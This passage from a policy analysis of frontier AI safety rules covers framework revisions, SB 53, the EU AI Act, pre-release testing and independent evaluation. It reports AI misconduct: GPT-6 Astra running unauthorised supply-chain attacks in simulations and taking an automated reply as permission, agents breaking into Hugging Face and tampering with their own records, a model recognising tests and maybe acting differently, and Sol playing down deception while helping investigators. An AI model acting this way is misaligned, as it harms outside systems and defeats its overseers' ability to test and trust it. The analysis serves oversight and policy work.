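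Someone who has read the full text therefore needs to check the redactions. Under SB 53, the developer must describe and justify its redactions and keep the full version for five years. Anthropic discloses each redaction and shows the full report to at least 200 employees. An outside reviewer must assess the redactions only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that could largely automate AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. Without such a review, the public mostly has to trust Anthropic's judgement about what to withhold.

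### Rules that the developer can rewrite

Publishing a safety protocol is of limited use if the company can move a threshold when one of its models gets close to it. Companies have often revised their protocols, and several of those revisions made the protocols weaker.

OpenAI used to promise that it would not release a model above "medium" risk. In April 2025, it said it would consider releasing high-risk models with appropriate safeguards, and even critical-risk models if a rival had already released something similar (Fortune, 2025). It also moved persuasion from its safety framework to its terms of service. OpenAI says that if it loosened its requirements because of a rival, it would announce the change publicly and still keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

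Anthropic gave up more, dropping its policy's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with plans it expects to carry out on its own and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but this condition may be hard to meet in a close race.

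The argument has some force, since a lone pause may only change who builds the dangerous model. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, concluded that honesty about constraints was better than commitments the company would not keep, and that the net effect would depend on how Anthropic applied the new policy and how others reacted.

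Anthropic then made four smaller revisions by July. Some tightened the policy, for instance by letting the Trust request outside reviews. In others, Anthropic twice redefined the point at which AI research counts as automated, which shows how hard it is to write a threshold. Google DeepMind revised its framework in April 2026, adding a new kind of capability level that it tracks. A review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged this an improvement but found the new governance section thin and the framework still reliant on internal judgement.

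In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite, because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company had not been monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A rule that applies only above a threshold gives no protection when the developer wrongly places a model below it. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% more computation. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which applies the framework, in July, but OpenAI said the team remained.

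The most detailed comparison of companies, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first overall with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI had 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. The grades for safety frameworks alone, with the main advice on each, were:

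| Company | Safety frameworks | What the institute recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | Restore the pause commitments and use quantitative thresholds |
| OpenAI | C+ | End the leadership's power to override the internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | C | Make clear who can halt a release, and add an independent audit |
| Meta | C- | Make thresholds measurable and set up audits |
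| xAI | D | Tie thresholds to release decisions |
| Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | D- | Publish a framework |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | F | Publish a framework |

The panel included well-known critics of the industry and chose its own weights, so the difference between a C and a C+ means little. Its specific criticisms are more useful because anyone can check them against the published texts. xAI, for example, has thresholds but lacks the second half of an if-then rule, a procedure that connects crossing a threshold to a release decision.

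Evidence that a company broke its own protocol is scarcer, partly because the company usually holds that evidence. Anthropic (2026) still lists on its website four lapses it found in its first year under the policy. It finished one round of evaluations three days late, changed a test without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and used one set of tests that was not designed to show the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It responded to the late evaluations by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, and to the missing margin by dropping the fixed requirement.

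In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. OpenAI was therefore interpreting a rule it had written itself, at least until the attorney general or a court took a view.

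Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with the framework it has published and may not make materially false statements about doing so. But the law sets no minimum for the thresholds. A developer can legally raise one if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. An analysis by the California State Assembly described the bill as a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than the one Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before.

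Companies have also begun to separate their legal documents from their voluntary ones. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules, and kept its Preparedness Framework for its wider practices, including those that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also covers SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. California can presumably enforce the compliance documents, but they may not include a company's more ambitious promises. The AI Office is in a better position because developers that follow the Code must justify their accepted risks to it, and it can have a model evaluated if it is not convinced.

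## Testing before release

Every safety protocol depends on tests, because a capability threshold has no effect until someone checks whether a model has reached it. The leading developers already test their models before release, but the rules differ on whether they have to, who sees the results, and what happens when a model does badly.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could carry out a serious cyberattack without human help.

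A company first has to choose which version of a model to test. A model changes throughout training, and the company saves copies, called snapshots, along the way. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's staff used several snapshots of it for their own work while it was still being trained. Testing an early snapshot leaves time to act on the result, but later training may add abilities that the snapshot lacked. Testing the final version avoids that problem, but by then the company has probably set a launch date. It is sensible to run quick tests during training and the full set at the end.

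The company then decides whether to test the model with its safeguards on or off. Some safeguards are built in through training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs, called classifiers, that check the model's work and block dangerous parts of it. Testing with the safeguards off shows what the model can do, and therefore what someone could do with it after stealing it or getting past the safeguards, while testing with them on shows how well the finished product resists misuse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, switched off the cyber safeguards for one set of attack tests on OpenAI's models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) therefore notes that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public deployment.

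The hardest step is drawing out what the model can do, which testers call elicitation. A model that fails with a vague instruction and one attempt may succeed with better instructions, the right software tools and more computing time. The number of attempts alone makes a large difference. If a model has a 5% chance of success each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is:

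1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 0.64

One tester could therefore report 5% and another 64% for the same model. The higher figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying without getting caught.

Testers next compare the results with the threshold, which is awkward because companies usually write thresholds in words, while tests produce numbers. Somebody has to decide, preferably in advance, which score would count as "able to attack a well-protected system". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, sorts the biological tests by whether they relate to the company's High or Critical threshold. A model that fails an easy test after a serious effort to elicit its abilities is probably below the threshold. A perfect score is harder to interpret, as OpenAI found when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, because it may only mean the test was too easy.

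If a model misbehaves in none of 50 test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 6%. This figure comes from a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of runs to get the upper limit at 95% confidence. It applies to real use only if the test runs resemble real use.

Finally, somebody decides. The company can release the model, add safeguards and test again, restrict it to some users, or hold it back.

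### What "mandatory" could mean

The weakest rule would only require companies to test their models. A company could find that its model is dangerous and release it anyway. A stronger rule would also make the company show the results to a regulator, who could at least object. The strongest would forbid release until the model had passed, which is roughly how most countries treat new medicines and aircraft.

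The heads of the AI companies disagree about how strict oversight of releases should be. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, modelled on the US aviation regulator, that would have the power from the start to block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees. It would begin with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become a condition for selling a model.

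The existing rules compare as follows:

| Regime | Must the developer test? | Who gets the results? | Does release depend on official approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, if the model carries systemic risk | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | No, but the Commission can restrict the model afterwards |
| California's SB 53 | As far as the developer's own framework provides | The public, in summary | No |
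| South Korea's AI Basic Act | It must assess risks | The ministry | No |
| China's rules for generative AI | Yes, for most services open to the public | The internet regulator | In practice, yes |
| Government tests in the US and UK | No, they are voluntary | The government testers and the developer | No |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers that follow the Code of Practice carry out a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market, and lighter tests at points they set in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter wrote that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to do this.

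The Code also contains something like a duty to pass, since a company that follows it may go ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. But the company itself decides what level of risk is acceptable and whether it has met that standard, and it does not have to wait for the AI Office to agree.

Under SB 53, a large developer only has to run the tests that its own framework promises and publish a summary of the results, so a company that promised weak tests could comply by running them. New York came closer to requiring models to pass tests. The bill its legislature approved in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments appear to have removed the ban.

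China is the main country where a model can fail a test before release. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. That covers almost any public chatbot. The accompanying technical standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When testers draw a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing.

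China has shown that a government can require a pass mark for hundreds of products. But its tests mostly cover what a model says, such as content that undermines the state, discriminates against people or infringes their rights. A set of test questions is a poor way to find out whether a model could break into a bank's computers or escape from its test environment. The rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, including those it only uses itself.

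### Government tests by agreement

At the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK government (2023) announced that leading countries and companies had agreed on a plan to test frontier models before and after deployment. In September 2026, this testing still depended on the companies' consent in Britain and the United States.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The government technology outlet MeriTalk reported that CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The government can test the companies' models before and after public release. Developers may hand over versions with fewer safeguards or none, according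 to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described these five companies as every major frontier lab in the country. That seems overstated, because the list leaves out Meta.

In 2026 the US had a scheme for testing models before release, but no law backed it. In May, the day before the new agreements, the administration was reportedly considering executive action on the pre-clearance of new models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Binding rules had evidently not followed by 16 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the leaders of the Senate.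 They asked for mandatory, enforceable standards and complained that the companies' recent commitments were "ultimately only voluntary".

OpenAI's Blueprint for Democratic Governance of Frontier AI also calls for mandatory national rules, with common requirements for testing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, annotated the proposal in June and pointed out that CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The rule would therefore be strict only if CAISI had enough people and tools to evaluate every release on time.

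The British arrangements are less clear. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no legal power to demand a model. The government signed general memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and AISI's publications show that it gets some models before the public does. Companies have reasons to agree, since government testers bring security expertise that a developer may lack. But a developer that disliked the findings could withhold its next model.

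### AISI's simulations of GPT-6 Astra

In one of these voluntary tests, AISI checked before release whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would go beyond its instructions during a cybersecurity evaluation. The result was awkward for OpenAI because the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. AISI had good reason to run the test, since AI systems had attacked real, out-of-bounds targets in several recent evaluations. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) links to reports of such incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and of one in AISI's own testing.

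To avoid causing another incident, AISI used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the outside world. Astra could issue commands and receive plausible replies, but nothing it did reached a real computer. The testers told it only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. They switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which might have blocked an attack, to see what the model would attempt.

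In UK AISI tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out a full attack on simulated software projects outside its task in 29.2% of runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. The older GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI gave it fewer tests.

Some of this behaviour came from unclear instructions. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, AISI told the model more plainly that anything not listed was off limits. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (about 8%). That is a large improvement for a change of wording, but 8% is still high when the instruction is so clear.

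Astra often requested permission before attacking. The simulation always sent the same automated reply, with the instruction to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that no human had written it. Companies increasingly leave AI agents to work for hours with nobody watching, so it is realistic to test what a model does when no human answers its request, even though a real supervisor might have refused.

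The most surprising result is that AISI found Astra to be worse than Sol, by a factor of more than four. In OpenAI's own simulations, Sol often went after forbidden targets and Astra never did. The scenarios differed, and the instructions probably did too, so both results may well be correct. But a regulator who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that Astra no longer had the problem.

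AISI published its findings on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI released the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), issued on the day of release, has a section on AISI's alignment tests, so the company presumably knew at least some of the results when it released the model. No law in Britain or the United States obliged it to wait. Since the classifiers were off during the test, the 29.2% doesn't measure how often the product on sale would complete such an attack.

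### Models that nobody has released

Astra was at least on its way to the market. Citing OpenAI's technical report, Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the company used the model with the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in only for internal research. If the duty to test begins at release, it may never apply to a model like that.

The AI Act arguably does not cover unreleased models. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary whose title means "when unreleased AI models enter the law's field of vision", bases this argument on the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. On this reading,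 there is neither a regulated model nor a provider with duties before then.

Pistillo examines two further exemptions. Article 2(6) of the Act excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. These exemptions make sense for a university laboratory, which would otherwise need a compliance department before running an experiment, but they are harder to defend for a company whose unreleased model can break into another company's servers.

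On the other side, two European Commission texts together suggest that testing must start long before release. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, and including all later development. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the part of the Code on systemic risk, describes evaluations as integral "along the entire model lifecycle". The Act itself offers some support. Article 55 mentions systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which may happen before training ends.

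Another argument is that internal use can itself bring a model within the Act. According to one of its recitals, the explanatory passages at the front, the rules for models on the market do not apply to a developer's own model if the developer uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. If a company used an unreleased model to write most of the code for its commercial chatbot, it would be hard to call that use inessential. Andrš concludes that companies cannot assume the Act exempts models they use only in-house.

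The lifecycle argument seems strong for a model that the company later sells. Once the model is on the market, the AI Office can ask what the developer knew during training and how it responded. The argument is much weaker for a model that the company never releases, because neither guidelines nor a voluntary code can extend the Act beyond its own definitions. For such a model, the Commission would probably have to rely on the internal-use argument, which no court has tested.

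Some have also looked at a sentence in Article 2(8) that excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Act uses this phrase for planned trials of AI systems outside the laboratory, so it is a poor fit for an accidental escape that reached Hugging Face's real servers.

Pistillo regards the whole question as open. The Commission's powers took effect in August, and Stan (2026) reported then, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, that the Commission could evaluate models before release. Whether it can evaluate a model that the developer plans to keep in-house depends on which side is right. Huxiu cites a Euractiv report that companies' internal models might soon come under the EU's safety rules, so the Commission may be leaning towards the wider reading.

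California's law is clearer on this point but also has gaps. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, so a developer can wait until release to publish its report. But the duties on internal use apply regardless of release, and a large developer normally has to send the state its risk summaries every three months. Illinois lists development among the activities it regulates, according to Huxiu, but its main disclosure duties also begin at deployment.

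Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other groups that wrote to the Senate wanted models to be examined more before both internal and external deployment. Such a rule would need to define carefully when it starts to apply, because developers can't test a model without running it. It could let them run a new model only in a sealed environment until the model passes a first set of tests, after which they could connect it to the internet or give it to staff. The model could still escape during those tests, as happened in July, so the law would also need to cover the security of the test environment.

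### Short deadlines, suspicious models and later updates

A strict duty to test would not by itself give testers enough time. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023. By April 2025, OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week, according to the Financial Times. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The lack of time affects outside testers most. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that they often have little time and limited access and information, which can make their evaluations less rigorous.

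The EU's Code gives at least 20 working days as an example of enough testing time for most risks and methods. OpenAI released Astra almost exactly that long after its first warning about the model, though some of the testing may have begun earlier. A legal minimum would help, but two months of testing would take up most of the time between releases. OpenAI published the system card for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2, 75 days after Astra came out.

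More time would not solve the problem of models that recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave several models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given one random test and one random real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and humans scored 0.92. Those models are well over a year old, and newer ones are probably better at recognising tests.

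Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so the original results probably made it look slightly better behaved than it was.

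A model may also behave worse when it recognises a test. Constantin reports that AISI acknowledged Astra may have acted differently because it had spotted the simulation. A model that thinks nothing is real has less reason to hold back, much as a player might rob a bank in a video game. The 29.2% figure would then be too high, but it would be too low if Astra behaved better because it was being tested. Nobody can tell which from the percentage alone.

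Developers are looking for ways round this. OpenAI's system card for Astra has a section on "metagaming", roughly a model's reasoning about how someone will test or grade it. Another section describes an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment with traffic from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding tool. Tests built from real work should be harder to recognise than invented ones. But they will contain few chances to do something catastrophic, because such chances are rare in real work.

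Companies also change their systems after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and it began to flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. The update had done well in the company's standard tests, but none of them tested specifically for flattery, and some of its expert testers had felt that something was off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. In July 2025, xAI changed the software around its chatbot Grok without introducing a new model, and for about 16 hours Grok posted antisemitic messages on X.

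SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, and the developer initially decides what counts as substantial. Full testing after every small change would be impractical because companies adjust their products all the time. But small changes can add up to a different product, and better tools can make even an unchanged model more capable.

Testers improve over time, so a test before release can only show what they knew how to look for at the time. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had found a way into Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had deliberately left no way in. The model had been on the market for 89 days when AISI published the results.

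## Independent evaluation and the access evaluators need

Astra left forbidden targets alone in OpenAI's own simulations, but AISI, an outside evaluator, found conditions in which it didn't. That is a good argument for the leaders' demand for independent evaluation. However, AISI needed OpenAI's consent to test the model before release, which raises the question of how independent an evaluator has to be.

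### Who picks, who pays, who publishes, who acts

An evaluator's independence is a matter of degree. It depends mostly on who picks the evaluator, who pays, who may publish the findings, and who can act on them.

| Evaluator | Who picks it? | Who pays? | Who may publish? | Who can act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own review team | The company | The company | The company | The company |
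| Auditor under Illinois law, from 2028 | The company, within legal limits | The company | The company, which must publish the report but may redact it | The company, or the attorney general if it broke the law |
| Non-profit such as METR | The company, by invitation | Donors, sometimes with free computing from the company | The non-profit, after any agreed redactions | The company |
| AISI or CAISI | The government, if the company agrees | Taxpayers | The institute, subject to confidentiality | The company |
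| The EU's AI Office | The Commission | Taxpayers | The Commission, subject to confidentiality | The Commission, which can restrict or recall a model |

A company's own review team does badly on all four questions, but it is still worth having because it knows the model best and can start work immediately.

Government institutes are more financially independent, since OpenAI doesn't pay the salaries at a body like UK AISI. UK AISI points out that state evaluators can also bring national security expertise to their tests. But in Britain and the United States, companies can refuse to give these institutes access.

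METR, a non-profit, takes no fee for this kind of work, but it can examine only what a company invites it to examine. An auditor in Illinois will have a legal right to see the relevant papers, but the company under audit will choose and pay the auditor.

The European Code of Practice defines independence fairly strictly. Under its glossary, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an evaluator is independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free of the developer's control. A fee alone probably doesn't amount to financial dependence, since an evaluator with fifty clients can withstand losing one. But there are perhaps a dozen developers of frontier models in the world, so a firm that specialised in testing them would lose a significant share of its income if any client left.

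### What each level of access can show

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could break into a hospital's network.

With ordinary access, the evaluator uses the model as a customer would. If the model refuses to help with an attack, the evaluator learns that the safeguards worked against that request, but not whether the model could have carried out the attack. The evaluator can find that out by testing a version without safeguards.

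If this version also fails, its written reasoning, often called the chain of thought, may show that a software tool crashed halfway through, or that the model recognised a test and failed on purpose. Customers often see only a summary, so the evaluator needs the raw text. Even the raw text does not always accurately reflect why a model did something, so it is more useful for raising suspicions than for confirming them or ruling them out.

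The next level is access to the model's internals, meaning the weights fixed by training and the numbers the model computes as it works. An evaluator with this access can suppress the activity linked to recognising tests, as researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They can also train the model a little further to see whether a hidden ability appears, which an evaluator who can only type prompts cannot do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that further training on a few good examples was often enough to bring it back.

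Evaluators need evidence from outside the model to answer some questions. Training records can show whether the test questions were in the training data and how an unwanted behavior arose. Only internal documents and staff interviews are likely to reveal whether a manager overruled the safety team.

Whether access is "sufficient", the leaders' word, therefore depends on both the question the evaluator is trying to answer and the result. Ordinary access is enough to prove the danger if an evaluator gets the finished product to attack the hospital, but a failed attempt does not show that the model is safe.

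Charnock and colleagues also proposed three standard levels of access. The lowest gives evaluators ordinary prompting and minimal information about the model, and the highest gives them full access to its internals and comprehensive information. They argue that deeper access lowers the risk of clearing a dangerous model by mistake. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from models to whole companies. Its four "AI Assurance Levels" run from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Labels like these would help readers, because "independently evaluated" can currently describe anything from a few days of prompting to months of work inside the company.

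### What the European and American rules require

Among the main European and American rules, only the Code of Practice requires outsiders to test a model before release, and it applies only to developers that follow it. These developers must have qualified external evaluators test the model for systemic risks. The evaluators should get enough computing power, engineering help to fix bugs that would make the model look weaker than it is, and adequate access, which may include the model's internals, its raw reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not store or analyse what the evaluators type without the evaluators' permission, because it could otherwise prepare its next model for the same questions.

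The Code exempts a company from using an outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one the company has already assessed or one that was on the market before the Code appeared. The second is when the company searches early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but fails to appoint one. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, and justify the lack of an outside evaluator to the AI Office.

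The exemption for a failed search is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it is easy to abuse. A company that offers a tight schedule and poor terms may well get no suitable applicants, and could then claim the exemption.

After release, the Code requires the company to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who keep to certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These protections would be at least as useful before release, when the findings could still stop a launch. But at that stage, a confidentiality agreement can keep an evaluator's report out of the file the company sends to the AI Office.

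Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance when the documents it has obtained are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, detailed rules on this access and on the choice of experts took effect on 10 August 2026. The law firm CMS noted that the draft rules let the Commission ask for model weights and the computers that host the model, which would cover most of the levels above.

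California's SB 53 requires much less, since a large developer only has to disclose how it uses outside evaluators. A company that used none for a model can probably say so and comply. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts such disclosure rules with the independent verification that Illinois has added.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire a third party for an audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), no other American AI law has such a requirement. The duty to have a safety framework starts on the same date as the audit requirement, although other parts of the law take effect a year earlier.

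The auditor has to check whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency, explain any material departures, and assess the company's internal controls. It doesn't have to test a model, so a company with a weak framework could get a clean audit for a dangerous product. The audit should be better at catching broken promises. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring its own framework for GPT-5.3-Codex, the public had only the two sides' statements to go on. An auditor could have read the internal records and judged whether OpenAI had followed the framework.

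The company must publish a summary and a copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but it may redact the copy first. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. Yet the act exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the state from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected the state to hold some.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

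The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is an unusually well-documented example of evaluator access in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the team's terms in detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data.

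OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions to investigate. Six were about which models took part, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, and whether they had concealed anything or worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. Everything else was out of scope, including whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its own inquiry and planned fixes were adequate.

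The scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, the kind of question METR had wanted answered. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies trace the motives behind serious incidents back to training, with independent researchers running the investigation or at least reviewing it.

The review also covered a narrow range of dates. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The investigators say the agreed window opened on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine the agents' later break-in at OpenAI.

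Within these limits, OpenAI gave them a lot of access. They received the contents of the agents' main message board (more than 70,000 messages and files) and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI switched off safety filters when they interfered with the analysis, and eventually let the team process ten times as much text per minute.

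But the investigators could not use the internal prototype model that had played the largest part in the incident. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model afterward, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't rerun the model with different instructions to see whether it would do the same again. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of data.

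To check whether the data were complete, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one. It estimated that the data covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board during the main week. Other evaluators could copy this check, but it can't rule out every problem, since some agents had been trying to tamper with their own records.

The extra visits changed the findings. The team had about 285 transcripts for the first two visits, and OpenAI supplied 1,196 for the third, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a joint project, was the name of an agent, usually the one that had organised much of the work. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, they would probably have misread part of the incident.

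Even six days was far too little time to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens, so the team left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Sol overlooked data, and its summaries often reflected the viewpoint of the agents under investigation, in one case playing down plainly deceptive behaviour. The investigators caught some of these errors but could not rule out that Sol had misled them on purpose.

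OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement, but it had no agreed power to rewrite the conclusions. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 pieces of raw reasoning. OpenAI let them publish thirty word for word, and they paraphrased others. According to the first page, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. The investigators also changed some emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their judgement calls, but they stood by their conclusions.

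This admission matters more than the missing fee, because METR didn't need OpenAI's money but did need OpenAI to give it access again next time. In the comments under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a post about the report on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that nobody should call such a report independent, and wanted an investigator with the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. This criticism seems too harsh on the findings, several of which were embarrassing for OpenAI, but fair about the terms of the investigation. OpenAI had also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings of its own inquiry, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so it chose both of the outsiders who checked its account.

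### Leaks, secrets and too few evaluators

Developers have good reasons to be careful about whom they give access. Anyone who can copy a model's weights can steal the product, and a version without safeguards would be valuable to criminals. But evaluators rarely need to take anything away, and they can work on the company's premises, as METR's team did. The Code calls for background checks on people who might get access to unreleased weights. Illinois lets a company restrict note-taking and copying, though an evaluator without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes.

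Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse access, since a confidentiality agreement can cover most of them. Redaction is the harder problem, as it is with safety protocols. METR's first-page statement partly addresses this by letting the evaluator warn readers that something important is missing. Letting a regulator read everything is a better solution. Developers that follow the Code must send the AI Office unredacted model reports, unless national security law requires redactions.

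Evaluators are in short supply. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third-Party Assessments* (2025) found that few organisations could do such assessments rigorously and securely. The forum is an industry body whose members might prefer fewer outside tests, but the Code's exemption suggests that its drafters saw the same problem.

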